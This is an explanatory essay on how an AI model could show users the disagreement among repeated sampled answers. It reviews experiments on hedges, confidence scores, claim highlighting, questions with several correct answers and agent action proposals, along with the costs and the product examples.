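The effect of repeating a source also depends on the number of repetitions. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, showed people up to ten social media posts in favour of genetically modified crops and one against. For one group, each favourable post cited a different expert; for the other, they all cited the same expert. After four favourable posts, confidence had risen by about the same amount in both groups. Over the next six, it kept rising in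 the group with different experts but levelled off in the other. A second experiment with posts against the crops had the same result.

So people eventually notice a repeated source, but by then it has had as much influence as four separate experts. Connor Desai and colleagues excluded participants who misremembered the experts' names in ways that suggested they had missed the pattern. People who pay less attention might discount repetition less.

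People also differ in how they weigh a consensus. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2025) asked 78 Americans to judge 60 real-world claims after reading posts about them. Almost everyone moved towards the consensus, but according to Connor Desai and colleagues, only 23% consistently gave more weight to a consensus from independent sources.

Agreement is usually a reasonable sign of accuracy, because people who know the answer agree with one another and people who guess mostly don't. *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,197 people, in which participants rated informants as more accurate and more competent when they agreed. This effect was weaker when the informants shared a systematic bias, so people can take a common cause of error into account, at least when experimenters point it out.

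None of these experiments used repeated samples from a language model. Users might discount agreement among samples more than agreement among articles, since they know one assistant wrote all the samples. But in Lee and colleagues' test, where one AI supplied every passage, almost everyone followed wrong passages that agreed. The experiments on repeated sources suggest that an explanation would help if it made the samples' shared origin as obvious as it was with the bear.

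### Conflicting answers or one vague answer

Two forecasters can express the same uncertainty in different ways. If one says the chance of rain is 30% and the other says 70%, they conflict. If both say it is somewhere between 30% and 70%, they agree but are vague.

*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reports three studies in which people generally preferred two vague sources that agreed to two precise ones that conflicted, even when both pairs gave equivalent information. They also considered the conflicting sources less credible. Smithson suggests that conflict may make people suspect the sources are unreliable, and that it also forces them to disagree with at least one source. People who hear two vague sources can agree with both and only have to accept the uncertainty.

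Most people avoided conflicting sources when the possible outcome was good, but they were almost evenly divided when it was bad. People preferred conflicting sources when a bad outcome was very likely or a good one very unlikely, perhaps because one of the two sources then offered some hope. People also found conflicting sources less credible, but this did not depend on the outcome in this way.

In *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions*, Dan, Sanghvi and Levy (2023) tested the same preference with gambles. Participants chose between a certain $5 and an uncertain prize of up to $120. In some gambles, two sources gave different chances of winning, such as 25% and 75%. In others, participants saw the range from 25% to 75%. They also chose directly between a gamble with conflicting chances and one with a range.

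*Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* reports a preference reversal. People treated conflict and vagueness alike when the alternative was a certain sum, but they overwhelmingly avoided conflict when they had to choose between the two. The paper suggests that people who see a conflict on its own interpret it as a range.

For an assistant, this could mean that users' reactions to conflicting samples depend on what else they have seen. Someone who uses only one assistant might read "1931 in seven attempts, 1932 in three" as ordinary uncertainty about the year. Someone who compares it with a rival that answers "the early 1930s" might prefer the rival, even though its answer is less informative. A company could then lose users by showing disagreement that its competitors hide. None of the experiments discussed here tested this, and people may judge one AI that contradicts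 itself differently from two sources that contradict each other. But Lee and colleagues measured a small drop in an AI's perceived capacity when its passages disagreed, which is consistent with Smithson's finding that conflict makes sources less credible.

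## In what form could an assistant show spread, and for which questions?

For a question with one short answer, the assistant can list the different sampled answers with a count for each, which is quick to read. For long answers, a small experiment supports pointing users to the few claims most likely to be wrong. When a question has several right answers, the samples may differ only because the model can produce more than one of them. Researchers tested these displays in separate experiments, mostly with scores that didn't come from repeated samples, so the results don't show which works best.

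### Six displays of the same ten samples

In the bridge example, seven of ten samples give 1931, two give 1932 and one gives 1894. The table shows six ways to present this spread.

| Form | What the user would see |
|---|---|
| All samples side by side | Ten short answers, seven with 1931, two with 1932 and one with 1894 |
| Grouped answers with counts | 1931 (7 of 10), 1932 (2 of 10), 1894 (1 of 10) |
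| One answer with varying claims marked | "The bridge opened in 1931", with the year highlighted and the other two years a click away |
| A single confidence figure | "1931 (70%)" |
| A hedge in words | "I'm not sure, but it seems to have opened in 1931." |
| A warning only when spread is large | "1931", with or without a warning, depending on the threshold |

The last three forms hide the alternatives, so a user who half remembers 1932 can't see that the model sometimes gives that year too. Most people will probably also read the single figure of 70% as the chance that 1931 is right, which is true only if the figure is calibrated.

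Listing all the samples works for one-line answers, but few people will compare ten long ones. Counts of how often each answer appeared are quicker to read, but they depend on software to group answers that mean the same thing.

A warning that appears only when spread is large keeps most screens uncluttered. As with weather ensembles, unusually large spread is also more informative than small differences in spread. But whether a user sees the warning depends partly on luck. If the model gives 1931 in 70% of all draws and the assistant warns whenever fewer than seven of ten samples agree, 35% of the people who ask about the bridge will get a warning. Warning only when fewer than five agree would reduce that to about 5%, but many more doubtful answers would then appear without a warning.

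### Hedging in words

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges with 404 people, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most also saw responses from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers adapted these responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and made half of the answers wrong. For two groups, half of the responses began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"), depending on the group.

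First-person hedges raised people's accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges raised it to 67.9%, which was not a significant improvement. People who had no AI did best, at 74.2%, because the AI was wrong half the time. The next table gives estimates of how often people were right when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

| What people saw | People right when the AI was right | People right when the AI was wrong |
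|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

The hedges appeared at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. Hedges probably helped by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others.

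These estimates also suggest when a hedge is worthwhile. In the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. If the AI is right with probability p, the gain and the loss balance when:

8.4 × (1 − p) = 3.0 × p

This gives p = 0.74, so a first-person hedge would help on questions the assistant gets right less than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the figure is 57%. Both figures are rough, because accuracy on hedged and unhedged answers did not differ significantly within either group, but they support keeping hedges for answers likely to be wrong.

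This experiment found no sign that selective hedges lead users to take unhedged answers as guaranteed. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group were right more often than people whose AI never hedged (43.6% against 33.0%), and people in the impersonal group did about the same. Seeing some first-person hedges may have made people more careful with every answer. It also made them less willing to use the system (2.9 out of 5, against 3.3 without hedges).

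Small changes in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% after "I'm quite sure it's". These figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. But the larger differences make it hard to put an agreement share of 0.7 into words.

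In the medical experiment, people still agreed with the AI 73% of the time after a first-person hedge, probably because a full explanation with links followed it. Microsoft uses these hedges as an example in its design guidance, but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with their own users.

### A score for the answer, each step or each word

A hedge at the start of an answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detail helps. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty, and three groups saw it in different forms:

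- a bar with one percentage for the whole answer
- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage
- the text with uncertain words shaded red, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
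| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often overall (73.0% against 67.4%), and the increase was about as large for wrong answers as for right ones. This may be because most words in a fluent answer have a high probability, so a page with little shading looks reassuring. Word probabilities also depend partly on phrasing, such as whether Feynman's birthplace is given as "Queens" or "New York City".

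People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps checked answers less often. They clicked a link on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without other sources. But people who saw it were no more accurate and were less confident in their own answers, so the diagram seems to have been a poor substitute for looking things up. First-person hedges increased searching, perhaps because a hedge gives people nothing to study instead.

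The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because the displays also looked different and used different scores. The model wrote its own percentages for whole answers and reasoning steps, while the shading came from token probabilities. Villavicencio and colleagues also kept scores that overstated confidence in wrong answers, to reflect how current models behave. A score that separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably might have helped people more in any of the displays.

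### Pointing to the claims worth checking

A reader with little time has to choose which parts of a long answer to check. For *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people read biographies and explanations written by a language model. The readers wanted to see the most doubtful parts first and the details only on request. One suggested starting with claims whose confidence was below 30% or 40%.

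The resulting system, U-Lens, highlights doubtful words, sentences and passages, as well as statements that seem to conflict. A panel beside the text ranks them by priority. Clicking one opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests what to do, such as searching the web or asking another model.

Eighteen people used U-Lens on one text and a simpler display on another. The simpler display labelled each sentence's support as low, medium or high. Participants had to prepare each text for a teammate and could check only five statements.

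| | Label on every sentence | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on statements without an error (of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements about the checked statements | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 3.9 |

All these differences were significant except the one in correct judgements. U-Lens was therefore much better at directing people to wrong statements than at helping them recognise that the statements were wrong. Nearly all the statements they checked with it were wrong, so someone who rejected every one would have scored far above 72.5%.

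The two displays scored sentences with the same statistical model, so the gain on those sentences came from ranking, finer marking and explanations, though the study doesn't show how much each contributed. The scores came from signals recorded while the language model wrote its text, including token probabilities, and not from repeated samples. Mei and colleagues trained the scoring model on about 7,000 claims that GPT-5.4 checked with web searches. A developer could use agreement among samples to build the same kind of ranked list, but that list would miss any error that all the samples share.

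Users may be especially unlikely to find such errors. Six of the 18 participants said that concentrating on the marked parts broke up their reading or weakened their grasp of the whole. One said of an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". In the hedging experiment, by contrast, unhedged answers did not make people less careful. A ranked list is explicitly a guide to where to spend limited time, so it is natural to ignore the rest. Eight participants also found the explanations too long or repetitive.

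### When several answers are right

A weather forecast has one outcome, so ensemble members that predict different temperatures can't all be right. Some questions put to an assistant have several right answers, and for those the spread of the samples can grow as the model's knowledge improves.

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two questions. Asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, a model gives the right answer, acetaminophen, in 18 of 20 samples. Asked to name an over-the-counter drug for a headache, it gives ibuprofen in 12 samples, acetaminophen in 6 and a wrong answer in 2. It is right 90% of the time on both questions, but if the assistant shows acetaminophen as its answer to the second, only 30% of the samples match it.

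To measure the effect, they wrote 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six right answers, such as requests to name one person who won a certain award within a range of years. They changed little between versions except the number of right answers. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Right answers per question | Model's accuracy | Confidence from agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|
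| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% |

When a question has one right answer, agreement among the sampled answers is close to accuracy. With more right answers, agreement falls while accuracy rises. Between questions with one right answer and those with six, agreement fell by 15 percentage points for the 70B model and 6 for the 8B version, probably because the larger model knows more of the answers. Agreement still carried some information when all four kinds of question were mixed, with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.80 for questions with one right answer.

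Their remedy is to add up the probabilities the model assigned to the sampled texts, counting each different text once. If the model gives two right answers a probability of 0.45 each and both are sampled, the total is 0.9. If the model is instead guessing among 50 names with a probability of 0.02 each, the total for ten samples is at most 0.2. This method raised the AUROC on the mixed questions only slightly, to 0.77. It also requires token probabilities, which developers can't always get. They can't use each answer's share of the samples instead, because the shares always add up to 100%.

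The display can affect how users interpret the spread. A user who sees "acetaminophen (30%)" may conclude that it is probably the wrong drug. Someone who sees "ibuprofen (12), acetaminophen (6)" can recognise two options, especially if the assistant labels them as suggestions instead of disagreement. Software could also check whether different answers contradict each other, since a bridge can't have first opened in both 1931 and 1932, but two drugs can both relieve a headache.

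Questions of taste and creative requests have no single right answer, so a warning that ten suggested cat names disagree would make no sense. Many requests mix taste with fact. Ten plans for a weekend in Rome should differ in which museums they recommend but agree on which day a particular museum is closed. As with biographies, an assistant would need to compare the factual claims rather than the whole texts.

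### When the samples are actions

An AI agent carries out tasks such as booking a trip or paying a bill, so its samples can be proposed actions. Software can draw ten proposals for the next step and carry out only one. Suppose that, for an invoice, eight proposals send the money to the supplier's usual account and two send it to a new account number from a recent email. The user would want to see that split before approving the payment, whichever account is right.

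Many differences between actions are harmless. An agent researching a topic might open any of ten web pages first and reach the same conclusion. The software should therefore compare the actions' effects, such as who would receive money or which files would be deleted, rather than the actions themselves.

An agent often can't run a whole task ten times, because it would repeat actions such as buying a ticket. Comparing ten proposals at each step avoids this, but a 20-step task would then need 200 draws. Small differences also add up over many steps. If 95% of draws at each step choose the same action, a complete run will make the most common choice at all 20 steps only 36% of the time, even if most of the other routes work just as well.

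An agent could use less compute by drawing extra samples only before actions that are hard to undo. It could show the spread when it asks the user for confirmation, which Google's Gemini Agent is designed to do before critical actions such as sending an email or making a purchase (*Release Notes*, 2026). If two of the 20 steps need confirmation, drawing ten samples at each of those and one at each of the others makes 38 samples in total. The experiments on hedges, scores and marked claims all used written answers, so they don't show whether users would study a split among proposed actions or just press "confirm".

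### What ten samples cost

Ten samples use about ten times as many output tokens as one. Suppose a question is 500 tokens long, an answer is 300, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token. One answer then costs as much as 500 + 5 × 300 = 2,000 input tokens. Ten answers cost as much as 20,000 input tokens, or 15,500 if the provider charges for the question only once. Grouping the answers by meaning adds to the cost.

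Sampling several answers takes many more tokens when the model reasons at length. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token answer, ten samples use 51,000 tokens to produce a three-line table of years.

Drawing the samples in parallel saves time but not money. If one answer takes 8 seconds, ten in a row take 80 seconds, while ten at once take only as long as the slowest. The assistant could also show the first answer immediately and add the counts when the others arrive, though some users will have stopped reading by then.

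Extra samples used to be worthwhile partly because they made answers more accurate, but this benefit is shrinking. In 2022, a vote among 40 samples from Google's PaLM raised accuracy on school maths by 18 percentage points. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) repeated the idea with newer models, using a language model to pick the most consistent answer. On questions that require facts from several documents, 20 samples improved Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy by only 0.4 points. On competition maths, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 98% with one sample to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, which used about 15 times as many tokens as one sample.

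Loo considers such gains hard to justify. That is reasonable for easy questions, but Pro's rise from 98% to 99.6% removed four fifths of its errors, which could be worth the money in medicine or engineering. However, the numbers are small. Loo tested Flash-Lite on 250 questions, and if the test of Pro was the same size, its errors fell from five to one.

Spread can still be as good a warning when voting improves accuracy less, but each warning requires more extra samples. Suppose an assistant is right on 98 of 100 questions and its samples visibly disagree on one of the two it gets wrong. Drawing ten samples per question instead of one then takes 900 extra answers to reveal one error.

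Stopping early reduces this cost. Loo cites one method that stops once the answers converge, which needed up to 7.9 times fewer samples and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy. Another cut the number of samples by about 70%. Both aim to keep the majority answer, however, and a display also needs the minority ones. Suppose the assistant draws three samples, stops if they agree, and otherwise draws seven more:

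| Model's chance of giving each answer | First three samples agree | Average number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 98% for one answer, 2% for another | 94% | 3.4 |
| 70%, 20% and 10% (the bridge) | 35% | 7.5 |

The rule cuts sampling by two thirds on the easy question. But on the bridge question, it stops after three matching answers about a third of the time, and those users don't see that the model also gives other years. An assistant could reduce sampling further by taking multiple samples only when a user asks for a second look or when the answer concerns something like a drug dose.

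### Products that have shown several answers

In 2023, Google's Bard, later renamed Gemini, had a "view other drafts" button that showed three responses to each prompt, according to 9to5Google (2023). The other drafts often added little or nothing, and recipes were the most common exception.

In April 2023, Google made Bard's drafts more distinct to help people with "creative explorations". That may have been useful for recipes, but it made the drafts less suitable as a sign of uncertainty, because some of the variation was now deliberate. In September 2023, Google also began occasionally showing users two drafts side by side and asking which they preferred, to collect feedback for improving Bard rather than to warn users about disagreement.

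None of the updates that Google listed for Gemini between November 2025 and July 2026 is about drafts. One of them, Gemini 3 Deep Think, explores several hypotheses at once to improve its response, but the announcement doesn't mention showing users how far those hypotheses diverged.

Bard also had a feature closer to the marked-claims design. From September 2023, its "double-check" button compared statements in a response with Google Search results and highlighted the statements it could evaluate. Because the button used an outside source, it could in principle catch an error that every sample repeated.

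Perplexity's Model Council, which combines answers from three models and marks where they differ, is a more recent attempt. Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026) reports that Perplexity introduced it in February 2026 after finding in its internal data that the best model increasingly depended on the task. The company said it planned to make checking answers across several models its standard workflow. At launch, only Perplexity Max subscribers could use it, according to *Perplexity launches Model Council to cross validate AI answers across top models*.
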